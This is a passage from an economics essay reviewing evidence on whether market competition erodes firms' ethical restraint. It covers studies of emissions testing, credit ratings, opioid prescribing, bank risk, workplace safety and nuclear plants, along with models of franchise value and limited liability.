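The size of an effect in these experiments is a poor guide to its size in an industry. Ziegler and colleagues' participants were 21 years old on average and were deciding about sums as small as 10 cents each. A company may have billions at stake, which makes restraint more costly, but its customers, employees and regulators can also see what it does, which encourages restraint. The same limits apply to experiments that frame the choice as a race between AI developers.

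Participants didn't have to cover costs, pay staff or answer to shareholders, so the experiments don't test the break-even constraint. They also couldn't make the product safer, lobby for a law or persuade a rival to stop. They could show restraint only by refusing a trade, which is the kind of restraint that replacement undermines most.

The laboratory experiments also simplify replaceability. In Ziegler and colleagues' unlimited market, rivals could replace everything that a person refused to trade, whereas estimates for oil and many kinds of timber suggest that rivals replace only part of the withheld supply. Nobody has shown in these experiments how people behave when rivals would replace 60 percent instead of all of it. If the excuse that "someone else will do it anyway" weakens in proportion to the replacement rate, partial replacement would preserve a good deal of restraint. But people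 might treat 60 percent as if it were full replacement.

Ziegler and colleagues asked uninvolved spectators to watch the trading and predict how many people would join in. The spectators' predictions were close to those of the traders, which suggests that the traders did not greatly exaggerate how replaceable they were, even though they had a financial motive to do so. But the traders earned a bonus for an accurate prediction and found out within seconds whether they were right. A board that forecasts what its rivals would do if it withdrew a drug gets no such feedback unless it withdraws the drug.

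Engelmann, Friedrichsen and Kübler (2018) found that people who behaved more morally in laboratory markets also tended to behave more morally in the kind of real choice the markets were meant to represent. This is evidence about individuals, but a firm's conduct also depends on who gets promoted, how it pays its managers and whether it survives.

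## Field studies of competition and misconduct

Researchers who study real firms can't choose which firms face competition, as they could in a laboratory. Rivals open where business is good, and those places may differ in other ways that affect conduct.

The results should also depend on what customers want, as Dewatripont and Tirole predict for markets with fixed prices. In some of the markets studied, customers reward a lax supplier, and in others they prefer one that behaves well. In other markets, customers neither see the misconduct nor care about it, and it helps a firm only by cutting its costs.

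### Drivers who want to pass

New York State licenses private garages, petrol stations and car dealers to test vehicle emissions. Drivers want their cars to pass, but when a dirty car passes, other people breathe its exhaust. The state sets the fee, about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere at the time of the research, so stations can't compete on price. Many also repair cars, and servicing a single car can bring in more than $2,000 a year. A driver whose car fails is 11 percent less likely to return to the same station the next year.

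Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million vehicle tests carried out by 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. They measured competition by the number of other stations within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, and compared cars of the same make and model, allowing for age, mileage and area. Each additional station nearby raised a car's chance of passing by 0.09 percentage points. About 7% of cars fail, so each extra rival prevented roughly one failure in 80. The first rival had about three times the average effect.

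Competition probably explains only a small part of the cheating in car inspections. Earlier research in California, Mexico and New York, based on an older test, estimated that inspectors fraudulently pass 20 to 50 percent of the cars that should fail.

The main threat to the inference is that stations choose where to open, and drivers in districts with many stations might look after their cars better. Bennett and colleagues checked this with 442 stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and so have no customers to lose. Pass rates at these stations fell by about 0.8 points for each neighbouring station. That makes them an imperfect comparison group, but they give no sign that districts with many stations have cleaner cars.

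Another check was based on a common trick in which a mechanic wipes the fault codes from a car's computer just before the test. The computer then has to repeat several self-checks on the road, and the test equipment counts how many are unfinished. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two unfinished self-checks, but newer cars were allowed only one, which made the trick harder. An extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 points and that of the newer cars by almost nothing. This suggests cheating but doesn't prove it, because upkeep can also vary more among older cars.

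Competition seems to have reduced the share of strict stations more than it increased the share of very lenient ones. Of the stations that never had a close neighbour, 10.9 percent were among the strictest tenth in the state, compared with 9.1 percent of the other stations. The difference at the lenient end was smaller and could be due to chance.

Each extra rival raised new stations' pass rate by about 0.29 points, compared with 0.07 for established stations. Bennett and colleagues conclude that newcomers lead the race to the bottom. But a newcomer with no rivals nearby had a pass rate almost one point lower than an established station's, so by these estimates it would need five nearby rivals to become the more lenient. Three quarters of newcomers stopped testing within two years, so newcomers had a strong reason to please customers.

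Dewatripont and Tirole's model predicts that a higher fixed fee makes firms laxer, because each customer is worth more. Bennett and colleagues compared stations on either side of the boundary between the $11 and $27 fee zones and found no clear difference in how they responded to rivals. This isn't strong evidence against the model, since the $16 difference in fees is small compared with the value of a customer's future repairs.

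### Companies that pay for their own ratings

Credit rating agencies publish opinions on how likely a company is to repay its debts. The companies they rate pay for the ratings, and investors read them for free. A company wants a high rating because it makes borrowing cheaper, while investors and regulators need an accurate one.

For decades two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), dominated this market. A smaller one, Fitch, then grew through mergers and new business. In the typical industry, it issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its growth varied by industry. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its share rose from 17 to 42 percent in real estate, but only from 12 to 15 percent in the main transport industries.

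In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used these differences to test how the two older agencies responded between 1995 and 2006. When Fitch's share of an industry rose by 14 percentage points, about one company in five received a rating one step higher, such as A instead of A−. When the researchers followed the same companies over time and adjusted for each company's finances, the figure fell to about one in nine, and the evidence was weaker. The effect was larger for companies with heavy debts, which gain more from a good rating.

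The ratings also became worse at predicting which companies would fail, so the higher ratings didn't simply reflect safer companies. In one set of estimates for industries where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as sound. Where Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely. Accounting figures predicted defaults as well as before, so companies hadn't become harder to judge.

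But Fitch's growth was not randomly assigned, so something else may have caused both its growth and the higher ratings. Becker and Milbourn found no link between Fitch's share and an industry's demand for credit. They also found that companies with lower ratings were more likely to seek a third opinion from Fitch, which should make the effect look smaller than it is. They acknowledged that they couldn't rule out every other possible cause.

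In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) also used Fitch's market share, but found no relation between it and the level of ratings once they allowed for unobserved differences between industries. The effect of Fitch's growth on corporate ratings is therefore in dispute.

The evidence from government credit ratings is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, reports that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after a fourth agency, DBRS, did. The number of competitors alone therefore couldn't have predicted how the two agencies would respond. DBRS appears to have been fairly lenient to win business, and pressure from regulators weakened this leniency.

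### Patients who want opioids

Between 2006 and 2018, sixteen American states began allowing nurse practitioners, nurses with advanced training, to prescribe controlled drugs without a doctor's involvement. Patients who wanted opioids for pain then had more prescribers to choose from. Doctors couldn't easily respond by cutting fees, because insurers negotiate these in advance and Medicare, the public programme mainly for older people, sets its own.

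The working paper *The Effects of Competition on Physician Prescribing* (Currie, Li and Schnell 2023, revised January 2026) used the new laws as a source of competition for general practitioners. It followed prescriptions in counties across the country and based its main estimates on the eleven states that changed their laws between 2009 and 2015.

The average general practitioner wrote 24 more opioid prescriptions a year, an increase of about 9 percent. Doctors would have prescribed less if patients had merely moved from them to nurses. Prescriptions for controlled anti-anxiety drugs rose by 7 percent. Doctors also prescribed opioids together with benzodiazepines, a type of anti-anxiety drug, for the same patient on the same day 13 percent more often. This combination can stop a patient's breathing, and official guidelines advise against it.

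Almost all of the extra opioid prescriptions went to patients who hadn't received an opioid in the previous six months. Currie and colleagues found much the same increases when they followed individual prescribers over time, so existing doctors prescribed more, and the increase didn't come only from laxer doctors replacing stricter ones.

The main concern is that the laws could have affected prescribing through something other than competition, or that states changed them when prescribing was about to rise anyway. Currie and colleagues found that opioid prescribing rose more where doctors faced more nurse practitioners, by about 27 prescriptions per 1,000 people compared with 19 elsewhere. They found no increase among specialists who don't compete with nurses, and little change in prescribing of drugs that the laws didn't cover. Doctors' patients didn't become sicker, and drug companies didn't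 pay doctors more. These results make competition a more likely explanation than a general change in medical practice, although the main estimates come from only eleven states and some are imprecise.

The evidence on deaths is harder to interpret. Currie and colleagues estimate that overdose deaths involving prescription opioids rose by about 10 per million people a year, or 22 percent. That is roughly one extra death for every 4,000 extra prescriptions, four times the national rate per prescription in 2012. They think this higher rate is plausible because the extra prescriptions went to patients whom doctors would previously have refused, and because doctors also prescribed more of other dangerous drugs.

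Benjamin McMichael, a law professor, reached the opposite conclusion in a paper for the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets. Using deaths from 2005 to 2017, he found that removing restrictions on nurse practitioners reduced opioid deaths by 5 to 11 percent. The two estimates may differ partly because the added competition can lead doctors to prescribe more freely, while allowing more nurses to treat patients can make addiction treatment easier to get. The change in deaths combines both effects, so the increase in doctors' prescribing is better evidence of whether competition changed their conduct.

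Doctors elsewhere seem to respond to patients in a similar way. Currie and colleagues cite Brekke and colleagues (2019), who found that Norwegian doctors were more likely to sign patients off sick when their workplace gave them stronger incentives to attract patients. They also cite Janssen and Zhang (2023), who found that competitive pressure helps explain why independent pharmacies dispense more opioids than chains do, including for non-medical use.

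Competition can increase dishonesty without increasing harm. Bennett and colleagues describe research by Snyder (2010) on American liver-transplant centres, which are non-profits. Centres that faced competition admitted patients to intensive care unnecessarily, because this made the patients look sicker and moved them up the waiting list. The centres' exaggerations offset one another, so the livers went to much the same patients as if every centre had been honest.

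### Customers who prefer good conduct

Some drivers will pay extra for a cleaner car, but they have no such reason to pay for a stricter emissions test. Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues (2023), in *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices*, studied whether competition makes carmakers cleaner when some buyers value cleaner cars.

In their model, two carmakers start with the same technology and one has a chance to develop a cleaner car. Let *v* be the number of times as much that buyers will pay for it. If the research succeeds, the firm can charge *v* times its cost and take the whole market. If the research fails, the firm has to share the market with an equal rival, and the harder equal firms compete, the less each one earns. The firm therefore invests until its chance of success is

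*z* = (Δ/κ)(1 − 1/*v*).

Here κ is the cost of research. Δ is the strength of competition, which runs from 1/2, when equal firms collude perfectly, to 1, when they compete away all their profit.

If buyers don't care about emissions, *v* is 1 and *z* is zero, so competition doesn't encourage clean research. If buyers will instead pay 25 percent more for a car that emits half as much, and κ is 1, moving from perfect collusion to full competition raises the chance of a cleaner car from 10 to 20 percent. This happens because a firm with a cleaner car escapes the price war, which is worth more when the price war is fiercer.

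Competition also makes cars cheaper, so people buy more of them. In this example, total emissions rise by 16 percent even though a cleaner car becomes twice as likely. If research cost much less (κ = 0.25), the chance of a cleaner car would rise from 40 to 80 percent and emissions would fall by 19 percent. Evidence that competition encourages clean technology is therefore not enough to show that it reduces pollution.

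Aghion and colleagues tested the prediction about research using data on 7,060 car-industry firms across 25 countries. They compared each firm's clean and dirty patents in 1998–2002 with those in 2008–2012. They inferred each firm's main markets from where it had filed patents in earlier decades, and used those markets to measure its exposure to competition and to buyers' attitudes. Firms shifted towards clean patents when buyers in their markets became more concerned about the environment, and the shift was larger where competition was stronger. A realistic increase in both concern and competition would have about the same effect as a 17 percent rise in fuel prices worldwide.

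The main worry is that countries whose people became greener may also have introduced subsidies or rules that favoured clean cars. Patents also measure what a firm invented, not how many clean cars it sold. The result shows that competition can reinforce customers' values. It is weak evidence on whether competition preserves restraint based on a firm's own values, because the carmakers in the model care only about profit.

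Studies of competition and corporate social responsibility agree less. Aghion and colleagues list six, including Flammer (2015), which used tariff cuts as a source of competition, and describe the results as mixed. Ratings of social responsibility combine many kinds of behaviour, and customers may value some, such as making safe products, while ignoring others.

Patients want some kinds of good care as much as they want painkillers, and Currie and colleagues report that competition between hospitals often, though not always, improves patients' health. Gravelle and colleagues (2019) found that having more family doctors in an area of England made patients more satisfied and slightly improved some measures of quality. Currie and colleagues' model predicts that competition will reduce treatments that doctors like to provide but patients would rather avoid, such as unnecessary caesarean sections.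 They cite two studies in which stronger competition did reduce the intensity of treatment. Competition can therefore make doctors laxer about one treatment and more careful about another.

Customers can also punish a firm for misconduct once they learn of it. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), a summary of research on corporate misconduct, reports that firms that misbehaved later did worse in their markets, but the effect was significant only for firms under competitive pressure. A monopolist's customers may be just as angry, but they cannot switch to a competitor. The researchers also found that firms under competitive pressure spent more on safety and had fewer injuries, and they conclude that competition deters misconduct.

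### Savings that customers don't see

Bennett and colleagues report that Cai and Liu (2009) linked competition with tax avoidance by Chinese manufacturers. Customers gain nothing directly from a manufacturer's tax evasion and are unlikely to hear of it, but a manufacturer that pays less tax has more money to survive a price war, which is the kind of advantage Shleifer described.

Evidence of this kind is indirect because firms that hide profit from the tax office don't publish their true profit. Researchers have to infer it, and since competition also affects true profit, an error in their estimate could look like a change in honesty.

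Pressure on costs can also change organisations that don't seek profit. Dewatripont and Tirole cite Arnould and colleagues (2005) as evidence that competition from profit-seeking hospitals made American non-profit hospitals pay more attention to their finances. Financial results came to matter more for managers' pay and job security, and donors responded by giving less. This fits the prediction that non-profits come to resemble their rivals when competition is intense. But the evidence concerns how hospitals treated their managers, and closer attention to budgets may or may not lead hospitals to treat patients worse.

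### How well the results fit the theory

The table compares the main findings with the predictions of Dewatripont and Tirole's model.

| Market | What customers want | Prices | Predicted effect of competition | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | A lenient test | Fixed | Laxer | Laxer |
| Opioid prescribing | A lenient doctor, for some patients | Mostly fixed | Laxer | Laxer |
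| Corporate credit ratings | A high rating | Negotiable | None | Laxer, but disputed |
| Car technology | A cleaner car, for some buyers | Free | None | Cleaner |
| Chinese manufacturers' taxes | Nothing either way | Free | None | More avoidance |

The theory's predictions match the findings where prices are fixed. Where prices can change, it predicts that competition has no effect as long as firms can cover their costs, yet researchers reported an effect each time. Each exception has a possible explanation. Dewatripont and Tirole themselves point out that carmakers used new technology to escape competition, which is different from a change in their ethics. The Chinese manufacturers may have had trouble covering their costs.

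Credit ratings are the hardest case to explain. Large borrowers can negotiate their fees, and the agencies were not in financial trouble. Moody's revenue grew from $457 million in 1997 to $2,259 million in 2007. Borrowers also could not easily take their business away, because S&P and Moody's had a policy of rating all American corporate bonds. Becker and Milbourn suggest that the agencies had less reason to protect their reputations once they expected a new rival to take part of their future profits. Dewatripont and Tirole's model does not include this motive. If Bae and colleagues are right, however, ratings were not inflated.

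The evidence may also overstate the effect of competition. Researchers tend to study industries where they suspect misconduct, and a study that finds a clear effect is easier to publish than one that finds none. An industry where competition intensified and firms behaved as before would fit the irrelevance result, but would attract little attention.

The safest conclusion is that more competition tends to lower standards when prices can't move and customers want the lax version. The two best studies found modest effects. In one, an additional rival led to passes for about one in 80 cars that would otherwise have failed, and in the other, new competition raised opioid prescriptions per doctor by 9 percent. These effects can still matter a great deal across millions of cars or patients.

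### More cheating or more cheats caught?

Fines, complaints and lost licences count only the misconduct that someone discovered. Suppose 20 of a city's 100 garages cheat and inspectors catch two of them. New competition then leads garages to watch one another more closely and report what they see. If 16 garages now cheat and inspectors catch four, recorded misconduct has doubled even though actual misconduct has fallen by a fifth.

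Competition can help expose misconduct. An honest firm that loses customers to a cheating one has a reason to investigate, and Bennett and colleagues suggest that firms may benefit from monitoring their rivals. Customers with more choice can also get a second opinion. A driver whose car fails at one garage and passes at another learns that one of the tests was probably wrong.

Misconduct can also increase without being detected. Customers who want their dirty cars to pass rarely complain, so a garage can pass more of them without anyone telling the authorities. In 2010, New York audited testing stations nearly 7,000 times. These audits, together with customers' complaints, led the state to revoke 66 licences and suspend 109. Those figures are tiny compared with estimates of how many dirty cars pass, so researchers who relied on them could easily mistake a change in enforcement for a change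 in garages' honesty.

The studies of emissions tests, ratings and opioids avoid most of this problem because they measure the conduct of all firms, including those nobody caught. Bennett and colleagues compared pass rates for similar cars, and Becker and Milbourn checked ratings against later defaults. Currie and colleagues counted prescriptions. A count can't show which patients needed the drug, but the rise in a combination that guidelines advise against is hard to explain as better care. Injury rates, such as those in the research that CLS Blue Sky Blog summarised, need more caution because employers usually record their own accidents. A firm under pressure can lower its rate by preventing injuries or by not recording them.

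## Whether secure profits make firms safer

If Becker and Milbourn are right about the rating agencies, competition can lower standards even among highly profitable firms, because it leaves them with less to lose. Dewatripont and Tirole's irrelevance result doesn't rule this out.

### What a firm stands to lose

Franchise value is the future profits a firm would lose if an accident or scandal ended its business. Suppose a chemical company can save $1 million by skipping a repair, which adds 0.5 percent to the chance of an explosion that would close it for good. If its future profits are worth $100 million today, skipping the repair costs it $0.5 million on average, so it gains by doing so. If they are worth $500 million, the expected loss is $2.5 million and the company makes the repair. In general, cutting a corner pays when

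*s* > *rV*,

where *s* is the saving, *r* is the added chance of ruin and *V* is the franchise value. In this example, the company is indifferent when *V* is $200 million.

At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a steady annual profit of $25 million is worth $500 million today, and one of $5 million is worth $100 million. A price war that cut annual profit from $25 million to $5 million would therefore lead the company to skip the repair, even though it could still easily afford it. Impatience has the same effect. At a discount rate of 15 percent, even $25 million a year is worth only $167 million today, and an executive who expects to leave in two years may discount future profits about that heavily.

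The calculation assumes that being careful doesn't put future profits at risk, but it can when firms are racing to launch first, whether in drugs or AI. If pausing for a safety test adds a 1 percent chance of losing the whole market to a rival, a firm with $500 million at stake expects to lose $5 million by pausing and $2.5 million by pressing on. Doubling the amount at stake doubles both losses and the gap between them, so larger future profits make rushing more attractive.

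### Damage the firm can't pay for

The chemical company's calculation also leaves out harm to the neighbours. If the explosion would do $10 billion of damage to them, skipping the repair causes them $50 million of expected harm. Yet even with $500 million of its own to lose, the company would skip any repair that cost more than $2.5 million.

Courts can make a firm pay for the damage it causes, but only up to what it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this limit affects the care people take. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage will treat the accident as a $30,000 loss. Likewise, an electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. Limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, stops the victims from collecting the rest from the owners.

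Suppose a firm that spends *x* million dollars on safety has a 10/(1 + *x*) percent chance of an accident that does $1 billion of damage. Spending $9 million minimises the combined cost of precautions and expected damage, and leaves a 1 percent chance of an accident. A firm with $500 million of assets would spend only $6.1 million, and one with $100 million would spend $2.2 million, leaving a 3.2 percent chance. A firm with less than $10 million would spend nothing. More wealth makes the firm safer, but it would spend the full $9 million only if it could pay for all the damage.

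These figures apply when a firm must pay for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If the required spending is $9 million, any firm with more than $250 million of assets will spend the full amount, because doing so frees it from liability. A clear legal standard can therefore increase a firm's care much as greater wealth would, provided that a court can tell whether the firm met the standard.

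Requiring firms to buy insurance could also help, because those with few assets have little reason to buy it voluntarily. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. But Shavell notes that cover may make customers less careful if the insurer can't check how careful they are.

### Banks with less to lose

Banks are the natural place to look for franchise-value effects because they can take risks with other people's money. *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000) models a bank that chooses between sound loans and a gamble that pays more if it succeeds but less on average. If the gamble fails, the regulator closes the bank, and the public insurer repays the depositors.

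Suppose a bank can make sound loans that return 8 percent a year, or risky loans that return 12 percent nine times in ten and otherwise lose so much that the bank fails. Its owners value a dollar of profit next year at 90 cents today. If the bank pays depositors 4 percent, sound loans earn it $4 a year on each $100 of deposits. Gambling on the risky loans raises the expected profit for the year to $7.20, a gain of $3.20, but the one-in-ten chance of losing future profits worth $36 is an expected loss of $3.60, so the bank lends soundly. If competition for deposits pushes the rate to 6 percent, the gain from gambling is $3.40 and the expected loss is only $1.80. In this example, the bank starts to gamble once it has to pay depositors more than 4.4 percent.

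Regulators usually respond by making owners put more of their own money into the bank. This gives owners more to lose now, but such capital is expensive, so it also reduces the bank's future profits and therefore its franchise value. Hellmann and colleagues show that for sufficiently farsighted banks, the loss of franchise value can outweigh the effect of the owners' larger stake, in which case a higher capital requirement encourages gambling. They recommend adding a ceiling on deposit rates.

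In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, fixed prices lower standards when customers want a lax supplier. A ceiling on deposit rates is a kind of fixed price, but insured depositors have no reason to prefer a reckless bank at a given interest rate. American banks under rate ceilings competed for depositors with advertising, new branches and free toasters, which wasted some of the protected profit but did not require risky lending.

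In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) tested whether competition had reduced the franchise value of American banks and so led them to take more risk. According to Hellmann and colleagues, Keeley found a direct relationship between reforms that increased competition, lower franchise values and the rise in bank failures in the 1980s. The crisis among savings and loan associations, which specialised in home loans, cost an estimated $180 billion in that period, or 3.2 percent of national income.

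Others doubted the theory. In *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, Boyd and de Nicoló (2005) called the evidence "mixed" and argued that banks can become riskier as their markets become more concentrated. In their account, a bank with few rivals can charge more for loans, and higher rates put off cautious borrowers and push the rest towards riskier projects. By lowering loan rates, competition can make the same loans safer, even as it reduces the bank's profit. In an earlier version, *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited* (De Nicolo and Boyd, 2003), they complained that the older theory had led regulators to encourage mergers as a cure for instability.

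Thin margins can also make a bank more cautious, because it can survive fewer bad loans. *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking* presents a model in which banks respond to competition by choosing safer loans. They still fail more often, because they have less profit to absorb chance losses. A rise in failures after deregulation therefore doesn't prove that bankers became more reckless.

*Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (Jiang, Levine and Lin, 2017) is the most careful of these tests. For most of the twentieth century, American states kept out banks from other states. They removed these barriers at different times for different partner states, in a fairly chaotic process that ended in 1995. When California opened to Arizona's banks, banks in southern California faced more new competition than those in the north because they were closer to Arizona. Jiang and colleagues used such differences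 to compare banks in the same state and year, so a statewide boom or policy change could not explain the results. Their sample covered 446 banking groups from 1987 to 1995.

Moving a bank from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure raised both the volatility of its share price and its average loss on its worst trading days by about 50 percent. Profits and franchise values fell, as the theory predicts. But banks also earned more from activities other than lending and made more loans to new customers, whom they knew less well. The increase in risk may therefore reflect poorer information as well as a weaker fear of ruin. Share prices measure risk to investors, and the study doesn't show how much of the added risk fell on depositors or taxpayers.

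On balance, this is good evidence that stronger competition made American banks riskier in those years. It supports a narrower conclusion about restraint, because most of the bankers in these models care only about profit, so they lend soundly only while they have a lot to lose.

### Money for safety, and a reason to spend it

A profitable firm has the means to be careful, because it can pay for training and new equipment. It may also have a stronger motive, because it has more to lose. Studies of accidents often find that richer firms are safer, but many of them can't separate the effect of means from the effect of motive.

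*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, its accident rate the next year was 7.4 percent lower, equivalent to a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, so the explanation is not simply that some managers are good at both making money and avoiding crashes. The link was strongest for smaller carriers. For the largest, profit had no clear effect on accidents, perhaps because they could borrow easily or because regulators watched them more closely.

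Rose found no sign that accident risk rose after the United States deregulated airline fares and routes in 1978. This is evidence against the simple view that more competition leads to more crashes, but accidents are so rare that a modest increase would be hard to detect.

According to Brigham Young University, a later study by its researcher Madsen found a more complicated link between profit and safety. The study covered 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. They were safest when their profits were much better or much worse than in the recent past, and had more accidents when profits were close to their usual level. A manager just short of a profit target can reach it by trimming maintenance, while one far above or below it has less reason to. If that explains the pattern, the risk comes from trying to meet the target rather than from low profits.

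Evidence from factories and other workplaces points more clearly to a lack of money as a cause of harm. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) matched injury records from American workplaces to the finances of the companies that owned them. A typical (one-standard-deviation) increase in a company's debt relative to its assets was followed by about 5.6 percent more injuries the next year. They also looked at three events that suddenly changed how much cash some companies had: a 2004 tax holiday on foreign profits, the financial crisis and large swings in the oil price. Injuries generally fell at companies that gained cash and rose at those that lost it. Cohn and Wardlaw acknowledge that any one of these results might have another cause, but the three events affected largely different companies, so a single other cause is less likely to explain them all.

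They also found that companies with more injuries were worth less. So some of the spending that companies cut would probably have paid for itself eventually, but a company short of cash can't always wait. This cash constraint resembles the break-even constraint, except that it can bind well before a firm makes a loss.

Managers do not always spend money on safety, even when the firm has it. In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. Cohn and Wardlaw report that the US Chemical Safety Board blamed the explosion partly on a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. BP was one of the largest companies in the world and could easily have afforded the valve, but the refinery's managers had a budget to meet.

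Higher profits can even make mining more dangerous. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) studied American metal mines, whose revenue depends on world prices that no single mine controls. When the price of a mine's metal rose by 1 percent, injuries and illnesses per full-time worker rose by 0.15 percent, and inspectors found 0.13 percent more safety violations. When prices are higher, a mine loses more revenue by stopping work for training or repairs.

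Mining companies often owned several mines producing different metals. When the price of one mine's metal rose, the company had more cash to share with its other mines, but pausing work at those mines cost no more than before. Injuries at those other mines fell. Charles and colleagues had thus separated the effect of having more money, which reduced injuries, from the effect of a stronger incentive to keep producing, which increased them.

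The franchise-value formula helps explain why. A temporary jump in price raises *s*, the immediate gain from cutting corners, but barely changes *V*, which depends on many years of profit. Steady profits should therefore encourage more care than a boom of the same size. The explanation also fits older evidence that workplace injuries rise when the economy is doing well.

### Owners who gain from staying open

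Secure profits seem especially desirable in nuclear power, since an accident could do far more damage than the owner could pay for. For decades, American utilities ran reactors under price regulation. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent producers. These producers had to sell power at prices that changed hourly, and some policymakers feared that they would neglect safety.

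*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared nuclear reactors sold to independent producers with those that stayed with regulated utilities, before and after the sales, and found that safety improved at the sold reactors. These reactors also generated more electricity. In *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, Hausman explains that managers in a competitive market gain from avoiding safety incidents. An incident can shut a reactor, and an independent producer earns nothing from a reactor that isn't running.

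The improvement may be smaller than it first appeared. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* re-examined one common measure, unplanned emergency shutdowns, and corrected problems in the data. The effect of the sales shrank considerably, and it was no longer distinguishable from zero without 2008 and 2009. Neither study supports the fear that competition would make reactors less safe, but both measure minor incidents, which provide little direct evidence about the chance of a catastrophe. The owners still had to satisfy the federal safety regulator, so they could not compete by ignoring its rules.

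*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) estimated that private-equity ownership of American nursing homes raised deaths among short-stay patients by about 11 percent, and found that nurse staffing fell. Families find it hard to judge a home's medical care, and a death among frail patients rarely threatens a home's income the way an emergency shutdown threatens a reactor's. Private-equity funds typically buy companies with a lot of borrowed money and plan to sell them within several years. The debt may have left homes with less money to spend on safety, and the planned sale may have given owners less reason to spend it, but the study doesn't separate these effects. It also concerns a change of owner, so it isn't evidence that more competition would have had the same effect.

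### When the harmful product is the franchise

Purdue Pharma had money and market power. Patents kept generic copies of OxyContin off the market while its sales were growing fastest. The company should therefore have been very careful, according to the simplest version of the franchise-value argument.

But OxyContin produced most of the profits that Purdue had to protect. Honest marketing would certainly have cost the company a large part of its future profits, while deceptive marketing put them at risk only if the authorities eventually acted. An airline gains nothing from a crash, so its future profits are a reason to prevent one. But a company whose product addicts its customers may profit from the harm for years, which gives it a reason to continue and to hide the evidence.

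Purdue's owners could also reduce what they stood to lose. In 2007, an affiliate of the company pleaded guilty to misleading marketing of OxyContin. According to the US Supreme Court's 2024 opinion in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma*, the owners withdrew about $11 billion over the next decade, roughly three quarters of the company's assets. Shavell's model takes a firm's assets as given, but owners who expect a large judgment can move money out of its reach.

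The case shows that shielding a firm from competition is a poor way to make it careful about a harm it profits from, though one case can't show how often market power leads to such harm.

### Pledges by firms with market power

Baumol thought a firm needed some market power to act virtuously, and firms with market power do often promise to treat people better than they have to. Bond and Levit (2024), in *ESG*, offer an explanation less flattering to market power. Their model covers the social part of environmental, social and governance (ESG) policies, in which firms pledge to give workers or customers a better deal than the market requires, such as higher pay or safer products. One of their examples is Bank of America, which raised its minimum wage from $15 an hour in 2017 to $23 in 2023.

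When a large employer hires more people, it has to raise the wage it pays everyone, so it hires fewer than it otherwise would. Suppose a firm can attract 100 workers at $20 an hour and one more for every extra 10 cents. The hundredth worker produces $30 an hour, and each further worker produces 10 cents less. Without a wage pledge, the firm stops at 100 workers. If it pledges to pay everyone $25, hiring another person no longer raises anyone else's wage, so it hires all 150 people who want to work at that rate. If it pledges $35, only the first 50 workers produce enough to be worth hiring.

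When firms compete in Bond and Levit's model, a moderate pledge makes a firm expand at its rivals' expense and can increase its profit. It also helps the rivals' workers, because the rivals have to compete harder for them. An aggressive pledge makes the firm shrink. Its remaining workers are better off, but its rivals face less competition and can treat their own workers worse.

Bond and Levit find that firms typically adopt stronger pledges as markets become less competitive. This gives Baumol less support than it may seem to, because much of what the pledges correct is underpayment or overcharging caused by market power itself. The best outcome in the model comes when several firms that care about their workers or customers compete over how generous their pledges are. If only one firm cares, it promises more than is good for society.

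In this model, only workers and customers benefit, and they can respond to a better offer by taking the job or buying the product. The chemical plant's neighbours can't do that, so the model gives no reason to expect a firm with market power to make similar pledges to them.

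## What happens to the harm when a careful firm leaves

A company that no longer wants to run a dangerous chemical plant can close it, sell it to someone who will keep it running, or keep it and refuse to build another. Companies may describe any of these as leaving a harmful business, but the three affect the plant's neighbours very differently.

Closing a plant ends the daily risk to the people it endangers, though rivals elsewhere will replace part of the lost output. If a company only refuses new business, harm falls slowly, as old plants wear out and old contracts end.

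If a firm sells a chemical plant and the buyer makes the same chemicals in the same way, the neighbours face the same risk as before. The buyer takes over all of the output, so the displacement rate is 100 percent. Harm therefore rises if the buyer is even slightly less careful than the seller, and falls if the buyer is more careful.

A sale also costs the seller little. Suppose the plant's future profits are worth $50 million today. Closing the plant would cost its owner $50 million, but selling it at that price would cost nothing, because the buyer pays for those profits. Restraint means giving up profit, so a sale at full price hardly counts as restraint.

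### Who buys polluting plants

Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, used data from the US Environmental Protection Agency to study what happens to polluting plants after companies sell them. Companies sold these plants in response to environmental pressure, and a 2022 draft of the paper describes firms selling their most polluting plants after an environmental incident. The buyers faced weaker pressure and were often firms that already traded with the seller or shared a joint venture with it. A seller could therefore stop owning a plant and still buy what it made.

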